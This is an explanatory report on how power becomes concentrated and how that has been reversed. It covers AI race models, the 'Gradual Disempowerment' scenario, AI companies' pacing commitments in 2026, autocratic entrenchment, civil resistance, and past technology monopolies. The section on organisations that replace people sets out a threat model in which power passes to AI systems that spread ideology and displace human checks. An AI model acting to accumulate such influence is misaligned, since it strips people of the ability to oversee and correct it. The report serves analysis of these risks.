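Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and so will a leader that sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

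Armstrong and colleagues built their model to study accidents and assumed a single winner, so it is not evidence that races produce one. But it helps explain why people race when they expect one. They call *e* enmity, but it can also represent how much a team loses if another team wins. If the winner could use its AI to exclude everyone else, *e* would be close to 1 even between teams that like each other. If the losers could rent the same AI or build their own a few months later, *e* would be small. In the two-team example with µ = 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 is enough to restore full precautions. A promise to share the prize would also lower *e*, but only if the other teams believed the winner would do so.

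The paper's main advice on the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. A single team would have nobody to race, so it could take every precaution, but it would also hold the technology alone. Merging therefore reduces the danger of an accident but increases concentration.

### Organisations that replace people

Competition might also remove the checks on power without anyone winning a race. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. It suggests that the second reason matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen an economy, state or culture that didn't need people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for over a century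 about 60% of GDP has gone to labour.

Once AI can do most jobs better or more cheaply than people, a firm that insists on human staff, or on human approval of every decision, is slower and has higher costs than its rivals. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing, whereas a person needs years of training. Hiring people also means paying payroll taxes and obeying labour law. And if workers expect machines to take over a skill, fewer people learn it, which makes workers easier to replace.

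How quickly this would change an industry depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose firms that keep people in charge produce 90% of an industry's output and grow by 5% a year, while the rest grow by 10%. The firms with people in charge lose their majority after about 47 years, even if no manager changes policy. If the rest grow by 50% a year, it takes about six years. There may already be a large advantage of this kind in AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, which develops Claude, was improving its models nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

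A law requiring human oversight could stop the shift, as long as firms could not escape it by moving abroad. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on such a law, because the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Firms that profit from replacing people would spend some of that profit influencing politicians and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Culture would also offer less protection. In the past, a community that ruined itself by following a harmful ideology could no longer spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology without any human community.

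*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the loss of human influence effectively irreversible. Past governments seized property and revoked rights, but they still needed people to work and fight. That left people with some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work and the fighting, neither limit on governments would remain. This would block strikes, elections and revolts as routes to reversal, because all three depend partly on people being needed. It would do less to prevent reversals that start among the powerful, such as through a conflict between two AI-run states or a quarrel among the owners of the largest firms.

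Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power in this scenario could pass to AI systems, perhaps spread across many firms, rather than to a few people, while people remain rich but have little say in anything. Humans would then lose their checks on power without ownership becoming concentrated.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or a collapse in demand while people still had votes and their work still mattered. Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answered "not necessarily", since each institution people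 might use to resist would also be under pressure. They establish that resistance could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, presumably because an owner who ordered an obedient system to put people first would still lose business to owners who did not. They describe a chain of plausible mechanisms but do not estimate how likely it is or how fast it would unfold.

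### How rivalry disperses power

Rivals can take away most of a leader's profit even if the leader keeps all its customers. Suppose the leader's model is worth 100 to a customer, a rival's is worth 90, and each costs 10 per customer to run. If the rival charges 10, the leader can charge at most 20, so it earns 10 per customer. Without the rival, it could charge 100 and earn 90. The difference of 80 goes to customers, which leaves the leader much less to reinvest in its next model.

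Competition also spreads skills, because companies hire each other's staff and copy whatever seems to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turn down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". This is one executive's account of his own company and it concerns safety, but the same hiring market can also spread knowledge of how to build stronger models.

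A leader's high profits also attract investors to its challengers, and customers who fear depending on one supplier have a reason to keep a second one alive. States often help the enemies of the strongest state for a similar reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a handful of lightly regulated AI companies racing for market share and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes. That investment also funds the companies behind the leader. Challengers may also come from outside the race for the best model. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in *The American Conservative*, suggests that open-source models could be the greatest long-term threat to companies that keep their models closed.

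But a price war can also end in monopoly. In the example above, the rival covers its running costs but earns nothing towards its next model, so it needs investors who will put up with losses. If they stop funding it, the leader's profit per customer rises from 10 to 90. A rich leader might even charge less than its costs for a while to drive them away.

Whether fierce early competition leads to concentration depends largely on whether winning one round helps a company keep its rivals out of the next. A leader with a 60% chance of winning each yearly round has a 0.6% chance of winning ten in a row. If it can use each victory to buy up the chips, cut off rivals' access to its models or have the law changed in its favour, and this raises its chance to 99% a round, its chance of winning ten in a row is 90%.

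A runner-up may also arrive too late if the leader can quickly use better AI to gain control of factories or a government, as in Davidson's example of a company with a nine-month lead. Rivals are therefore more likely to disperse power when they stay close together, can finance their losses and can learn from the leader, and more likely to concentrate it when the prize is large, arrives suddenly and lets the winner exclude the others.

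### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of whether real competitors feel pressure to race, although much of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's policy had been to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with a new version. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version dropped a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

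Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" for the withdrawal of its promise. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The company was therefore responding to a situation it expected, and a race can begin this way before any developer has fallen behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping promises a company would not follow, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

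In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, its main rival, OpenAI, argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By August it had 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, as Fortune (2026) reported. They did not ask any one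 company to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) distinguished in *We Must Pace the Frontier* between steps one company could take alone and steps that required others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees without waiting for anyone else. Limiting the rate of progress would require coordination across the industry in democratic countries, with government support, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call to slow down but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the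 public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Laboratories would then continue to race each other without the public seeing their progress.

Governments also saw AI as a competition. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American monopoly. Each country could fear that a slowdown would favour the other.

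Some critics think that coordination would itself concentrate the market. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (Il Foglio, 2026) argues that a company gains an advantage when the state imposes on its rivals a burden the company has already accepted. This objection is strongest against costly rules that bind every developer, since small firms can least afford them. A limit on development speed that applied only to the most advanced models could instead reduce concentration by letting followers catch up.

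On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. He wanted a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. *Tech Trenches' Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the delay. It also reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

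Even a short delay is some evidence that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. It fits the version of the race model in which all competitors know each other's capabilities and the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race in September. *Freedom Bunker's Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reported that Google had released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If those releases narrow the gap, another six-week delay would use up a larger share of Anthropic's lead.

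## How rulers entrench themselves and how entrenched rule has ended

Unlike a company, a government can write the rules it has to obey, including the rules for removing it. Whoever controls the legislature can decide who may vote and which parties may run. A ruler who controls the budget can reward supporters and ruin opponents, and one who controls the police can intimidate people who can't be bought off. Each kind of control makes the others easier to keep.

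*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how Poland's Law and Justice party tried to entrench itself after winning power in 2015. In January 2016, a new law let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television. The party also refused to recognise judges whom the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and put loyalists in their place. Despite these changes, it lost the 2023 election.

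### Legal power and de facto power

A group that loses office may still get its way. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes *de jure* power, which a group gets from political institutions such as elections, from *de facto* power, which comes from its wealth, weapons or ability to organise. In the paper's model, a small elite and a large group of citizens compete in every period. The winner chooses that period's economic rules and the next period's political system.

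The elite has more reason to invest in de facto power because each member has more at stake. Suppose a law that holds down wages moves 100 million a year from a million workers to 100 landowners. Each landowner gains 1 million and each worker loses 100. Hardly any worker will pay much to fight the law, so in the model the landowners do all the spending. The workers' power comes from their votes, if they have them, and from occasionally managing to organise, which happens at random in the model.

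Suppose that under a dictatorship the landowners spend 50 on bribes, lobbyists and thugs, which gives them a 60% chance of winning. Democracy then gives the workers an advantage that costs 20 to match. The landowners now spend 70, and their chance of winning is still 60%. Winning is worth at least as much to them as before, and influence costs the same per unit, so they keep buying it until they have fully offset the workers' advantage.

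That exact result depends on convenient assumptions, especially that money buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If it buys less, the offset is only partial and citizens win more often in a democracy. But even with a partial offset, a reform can achieve much less than the constitutional change suggests.

Under the same assumptions, giving citizens a somewhat larger advantage makes the elite win more often, because the elite has more to lose from democracy and spends more to prevent it. If the advantage is large enough, the elite may give up, and democracy then becomes permanent. A small reform can therefore fail where a larger one would succeed, as in the earlier toy model where the government stopped pushing too soon.

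Acemoglu and Robinson also consider the case where overthrowing a democracy takes more power than influencing its economic laws. The elite may then keep elections in place and still get the laws it wants, which they call *captured democracy*. Their main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, former slaves gained freedom and the vote, but landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy by restricting workers' movement, taking away their right to vote and using violence, including lynching. The region stayed relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century.

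The South illustrates the model but does not test it. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that studies disagree about how much democracy changes economic policy. In nineteenth-century Britain, for instance, democracy brought important changes. They advise reformers to change several things at once. Along with extending the vote, a government could stop local violence, keep the old elite from taking over political parties, and make labour markets competitive so that there is less to gain from controlling politics.

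### Promises nobody can enforce

A ruler in trouble can promise to share power later, but he may have no reason to do so once he is safe. This is the *commitment problem*, which arises when an actor cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is stronger.

Suppose protesters could overthrow a ruler this year. They would lose 30 in the revolt and then gain 10 a year for ten years, for a net gain of 70. The ruler offers them 8 a year for ten years if they go home. If he kept his promise, they would get 80 and he would stay in power, so both sides would prefer the deal to a revolution. But once the protesters have gone home, he will do better next year by paying nothing. They expect this, so they count only on the first payment of 8, and they revolt.

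A ruler can make his promises credible by giving up something he cannot easily take back, such as command of the army. Extending the vote has often served the same purpose, though the history of the American South shows that a determined elite can take the vote back too. A promise to share the gains from winning an AI race can also be broken, unless someone else can still enforce it afterwards.

A dictator considering resignation also has to judge whether his successors will keep their promises. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that 69% of personalist dictators (those whom neither a party nor the army can restrain) faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. The opposition may promise a dictator immunity if he resigns, but a personalist regime rarely leaves behind a strong party or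 professional army that could make the new government keep its word. Geddes and her colleagues think this helps explain why such dictators seldom negotiate their exit. Personalist dictators escaped punishment more often when a democracy followed (36%) than when another autocracy did (16%).

### The people a ruler needs

A ruler cannot guard every street or collect every tax himself, so he needs soldiers who will fire when ordered, officials who will carry out his decisions, and people who produce something he can tax. He also needs close supporters, who could replace him.

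A ruler may need the support of only a small group. Geddes and colleagues discuss a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others in which a ruler keeps the loyalty of a "winning coalition" drawn from a larger pool of possible supporters. Suppose he needs 100 of 10,000 officers. If a rival would choose his own 100 at random, an officer who helps the rival seize power has only a 1% chance of being chosen, so a modest reward from the current ruler will keep that officer loyal. If a ruler needs 5,000 of the 10,000, the chance is 50% and the ruler must offer a larger reward. Geddes and colleagues put less weight on the size of the group than on whose interests it represents and whether it can restrain the leader.

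Supporters also watch each other. Imagine ten garrison commanders facing a protest. The first will refuse to shoot whatever happens, the second will refuse if one other has, the third if two others have, and so on, so all ten end up refusing. If the ruler bribes the second commander to hold out until three others have refused, the refusals stop at one. The protesters and nine of the ten commanders are exactly the same in both cases, which is one reason why it is so hard to predict when a regime will collapse. (Automated soldiers and police could remove this danger for the ruler altogether.)

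### After the dictator falls

Geddes and colleagues collected data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. Egypt's regime survived the assassination of President Anwar Sadat by Islamic extremists because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. When clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979, one autocratic regime ended and another began.

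About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of those regimes gave way to another autocracy. So fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Most of the others don't count as reversals in this report, because power stayed with a small group or moved to a different one.

The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. The median unbroken period of autocracy, which can contain several regimes, lasted 23 years in one of the two other datasets that Geddes and colleagues examined and 28 years in the other. If the yearly risk were constant, a regime would have about a 4.8% chance of falling each year, and a period of autocracy would have a 2.4–3% chance of ending. At those rates, fewer than one in ten periods of autocracy would last a century.

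Fewer than one in five regimes that ended through a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a rule change by insiders. This does not show that force prevents democracy, because Geddes and colleagues did not adjust these figures for other differences between the countries. Rulers may agree to elections mainly where democracy already has good prospects. But the pattern is discouraging for personalist dictatorships, the most concentrated regimes. More than 80% of them ended by force, and they were the least likely type to become democracies.

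### When a ruler dies

Even a ruler whom nobody can vote out will eventually die. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) studies what difference a ruler's death makes by comparing assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Simply comparing countries before and after an assassination could mislead, because people may be more likely to try to kill a ruler when the country is already changing. But once somebody has fired a gun or planted a bomb, success often depends on luck. In 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall minutes after Hitler had left.

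Jones and Olken's working paper covered 298 assassination attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded, according to Reason's *Kill Joy*. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one, and Jones and Olken describe these moves as sustained. In democracies, assassinations had little effect.

This is better evidence than most on the subject, because luck makes the two groups comparable. But some of the 59 victims led democracies, so the result rests on fewer than 59 deaths. The comparison also does not show whether killing a dictator opens the way to democracy or whether a dictator who survives becomes more repressive. An effect of 13 points means that most killings of autocrats did not cause a move towards democracy.

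### Mass campaigns

Most people who want to end a dictatorship cannot kill the dictator, but they can refuse to cooperate with him. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their aim 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones.

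Their explanation is that more people can join a nonviolent campaign, since it doesn't require them to fight or live in hiding. A larger crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of soldiers, which makes the soldiers less willing to shoot. Strikes and boycotts also cost the ruler money. But campaigns are not randomly assigned to be violent or nonviolent. Some violent campaigns may have begun because the government had already crushed peaceful protest, and those would have been hard to win by any method.

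The success rate has since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% had since 2010, compared with about 8% of violent ones. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had also fallen, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Chenoweth thinks recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations, which are quicker to organise than strikes but put less pressure on the people who keep a government running. Governments have also adapted, for instance by using social media to watch protesters and spread false stories about them.

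The lower success rate therefore has at least two possible causes. Campaigns may have become weaker, in which case better organisation might restore their success. Governments may also have become better at surviving them, so that even the methods that worked in the 1990s might now fail.

### Recoveries that may not last

Many slides towards autocracy end before the ruler has fully entrenched himself. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studies "democratic turnarounds", when a country becomes substantially less democratic and then recovers soon afterwards. It measures these changes on a 0–1 index of electoral democracy from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. In Zambia, for instance, the government restricted free speech and assembly for several years before voters removed President Edgar Lungu in 2021, and the new government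 restored many freedoms.

Nord and colleagues found 98 cases in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022 in which a slide towards autocracy was turned around. This happened in 48% of all slides, and in 70% of those in the last 30 years. In 93% of the turnarounds, democracy returned to roughly its earlier level or rose above it, so about 45% of all slides ended this way.

These figures mostly describe rulers who had not been in power for long. Nord and colleagues count a recovery only if it starts within five years of the end of the slide. They exclude Ghana's return towards democracy in 1992, for example, because Jerry Rawlings had by then ruled for more than a decade after his coup, mostly without serious opposition. Many of the countries had also never been democracies. For slides that began in a democracy during the last 30 years, V-Dem gives a rate of 42% for recoveries that followed a breakdown.

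Bianchi and colleagues object that many of these recoveries did not produce lasting democracies. Of 68 U-turns that brought a country back to roughly its earlier level, 36 started and ended below the line for democracy. Before 1994, about 82% of the countries that had returned to democracy maintained their new level for five years. After 1994, only Mali and Malawi did, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

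Their percentages don't match their counts exactly, and five of the 21 recoveries after 1994 ended in 2022, the last year of the data, which was too recent to judge them. Without those five, the success rate is still only two in 16, or 12.5%. A more serious weakness is that a country fails their test if its score drops by more than 0.05. A fall from 0.70 to 0.64 counts as a failed recovery even though the country remains well above 0.5, their threshold for democracy. So the failure rate of almost 90% doesn't mean that almost 90% of the countries returned to autocracy.

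Their explanation for the failures is still persuasive. When Law and Justice lost power in Poland, judges it had appointed remained on the Constitutional Tribunal and a friendly president could still veto reforms. Donald Tusk's new government could obey the rules and let those officials obstruct it, or break the rules to remove them and weaken the rule of law further. New leaders may also decide to keep the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema, who had been imprisoned under Lungu, campaigned for democracy, but his government later prevented opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. This is another example of the commitment problem, since voters could not hold him to his promises once he had won.

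A separate count by Somer and McCoy (2026) is almost as discouraging. Of 25 countries where elected governments had eroded democracy since 1990, only four returned to their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka stayed there for more than five years. Yet Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of a failed recovery, because its reforming president tried to install his authoritarian predecessor as prime minister in 2018. Such counts evidently depend heavily on how researchers define recovery.

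According to AlterNet's *Still 'at risk'*, Nord and Cheeseman agree that democracies now decline differently than they once did. Before the 1990s, coups and revolutions more often toppled them, whereas elected leaders now tend to dismantle them gradually. That may help explain why older recoveries lasted longer, since removing a junta leaves fewer apparently lawful appointments to undo. Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* also provides evidence against the view that countries normally settle into autocracy. Across 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, it found that autocracy's apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after accounting for historical composition (roughly, which regimes existed when).

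More recent data support the critics' warning about relapse. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* lists 44 countries that are moving towards autocracy, including 20 where an earlier move towards democracy has failed. IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* reported that the list includes Slovenia and Moldova, which researchers had previously counted as recoveries. Relapses are evidence that power is hard to keep dispersed. They don't show that dispersing it is impossible, because a country that keeps moving back and forth is not locked in to autocracy.

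### Does it take a catastrophe?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in economic inequality since the Stone Age have come mainly from mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague. War destroys property and brings heavy taxes. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of reported income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Revolutionaries seize land and businesses, and when a state collapses, the rich lose the protection that made them rich. Plague kills workers, so the survivors can demand higher wages.

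Inequality can also fall while political power becomes more concentrated, and such a fall does not count as a reversal of that concentration. Communist revolutionaries, for example, took land from its owners and gave one party control of the state.

Critics dispute how regular the pattern is. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that a plague around 1630 killed about a third of the people of northern Italy without bringing the lasting fall in inequality that followed the Black Death. By then, wealthy families had inheritance arrangements that kept their estates together. Inequality also fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without a catastrophe, though Scheidel doubts that such declines are large or durable enough to refute him.

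The economist Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that wealth in Western countries became more evenly spread during the twentieth century mainly because ordinary households acquired homes and pension savings, and less because of war and taxes on the rich. If he is right, wealth can disperse without mass death, but this takes decades and requires most people to earn enough to save. Workers' gains after the Black Death also depended on landowners needing their labour.

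## When rivals copy a monopolised technology

Strikes and revolts weaken a leader from within, and rivals outside its territory can also weaken it by acquiring the technology that put it ahead. Britain in the eighteenth century and the United States after 1945 tried to prevent this, but eventually lost their monopolies.

### What a copier needs

A rival copying a technology needs the designs, the necessary components and materials, and enough industry to make the product in quantity. Building a factory takes years, even if a spy can photograph the designs in one night. The rival also needs tacit skill, or practical know-how that nobody has fully written down, which usually spreads only when skilled people move.

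The time a stolen design saves depends on which other steps have to wait for it. If a rival needs three years to work out a design and four to build the plant, and can do both at once, it finishes in four years. A spy who delivers the design on the first day saves it no time. If the rival can't start on the plant until the design is done, it needs seven years, and the spy saves it three. So secrecy delays a rival only when it protects the slowest step, or a step that must be finished before the slowest one can start.

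### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with such weapons until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials had disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the country's wartime research, thought a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take the Soviets twenty.

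US intelligence forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the first estimate, made in October 1946, put the bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one, and they repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test.

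The analysts' main error concerned uranium. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that was often only 1–2% uranium. The Americans and British had taken control of supplies in other countries and restricted equipment exports, and the analysts assumed that these measures were working.

Then a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3–5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was refining uranium, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts reasoned that known Soviet reserves could not support a programme of that size, and concluded that the programme must be going badly. Steury explains that the Soviets were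 already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of. A year later the CIA accepted that it had underestimated the reserves. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, raised the number of bombs expected but still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first.

Espionage helped the Soviets a good deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb closely followed that design. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, espionage saved the Soviets two or three years.

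Stolen American bomb designs could save the Soviet Union only so much time, because the design was not the slowest step. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and its first production reactor started only in June 1948. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them prisoners. German scientists helped to refine the uranium. After Hiroshima, Soviet physicists also knew that a bomb would work, which no American secrecy could have hidden from them.

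The Soviets seemed to copy the hydrogen bomb even faster. They first tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. They had already tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to a CIA history quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, but that device used a more limited design.

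### Giving up the bomb, or fighting to keep it

The United States conditionally offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations' Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

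The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with every country first banning atomic weapons and destroying its stocks, and talks about controls following, with the veto intact. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

The commitment problem arose again in both the American and Soviet plans to control atomic weapons. Under the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have opened their mines and laboratories to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, with no way to make the Americans keep the rest of the bargain. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no means of detecting a secret Soviet programme. Even after the United States disarmed, its engineers would have known how to build another bomb. It's unclear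 whether better terms would have helped, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and may never have intended to stop.

A few people proposed keeping the monopoly by force. Groves argued in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The government disowned his speech, and President Truman said a week later that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

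The United States held back partly because of moral objections, but it also lacked the means. It had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, none of them kept assembled. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Americans also could not have relied on hitting the Soviet bomb programme, because they did not know about some of its mines. To remain the only nuclear power, they would have had to occupy the Soviet Union, or inspect it by force, for as long as anyone there wanted a bomb.

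The bad forecasts presumably also encouraged delay. In 1948, anyone who expected the Soviet bomb in 1953 could think that five years remained, during which the American stockpile would keep growing.

The United States could probably have delayed the Soviet bomb by fighting a terrible war, but it is hard to see how it could have kept its monopoly permanently with the weapons and intelligence of the 1940s. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a future technological leader would do if it could find and disable a rival's programme easily and without a war.

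### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial technology at home. A law of 1719 punished people who recruited British artisans to work abroad, and later acts banned the export of tools and textile machines. By the end of the eighteenth century, artisans who emigrated could lose their nationality and property, and recruiters risked a £500 fine and a year in prison.

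Samuel Slater broke these laws in 1789 when he left England for the United States. He was 21 and had served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire with a business partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water frame spun cotton by water power. Slater took no drawings with him, and he is said to have travelled disguised as a farm labourer. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought spinning machines modelled on Arkwright's but could not get them to work properly. Slater used his experience, with the help of local craftsmen, to get water-powered machines spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

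French ironmasters also found that they needed experienced workers to copy British methods. British iron technology was perhaps 35 years ahead of theirs when Georges Dufaud visited Wales in 1817, and he later brought over about fifty workers at great expense. He told a government inquiry in the late 1820s that the Frenchmen he had trained, who had started in their early twenties, wasted more fuel and iron than men who had learned the work as children. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, likewise notes that foreign buyers of machines or designs often made little progress without experienced engineers.

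The bans were very hard to enforce. Port officials could not easily tell skilled mechanics from labourers, and fishermen carried machines across the Channel in pieces. The historian J. R. Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, the government body that oversaw much of the policy, to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable.

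British machine-makers wanted to sell abroad, while many textile manufacturers feared that foreigners would use the machines to compete with them. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, so a mechanic could legally go to France and build machines there that he was barred from exporting. Exporters could apply for a licence, and between 1825 and 1843 the Board of Trade refused only about 10% of 2,098 applications. Parliament then lifted the ban. By that time continental and American workshops were making more of their own machines, and the ban was mainly reducing British firms' sales.

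Economic historians can show that people and machines left Britain despite the bans, but it's much harder to show how many more would have left without the bans, because a mechanic who stayed home out of fear leaves no record. Harris found that French recruiters in Britain worried about arrest and that some of the workers they hired were caught. Slater's machines started running 21 years after Arkwright patented the water frame, so a technology could take decades to spread even if it leaked.

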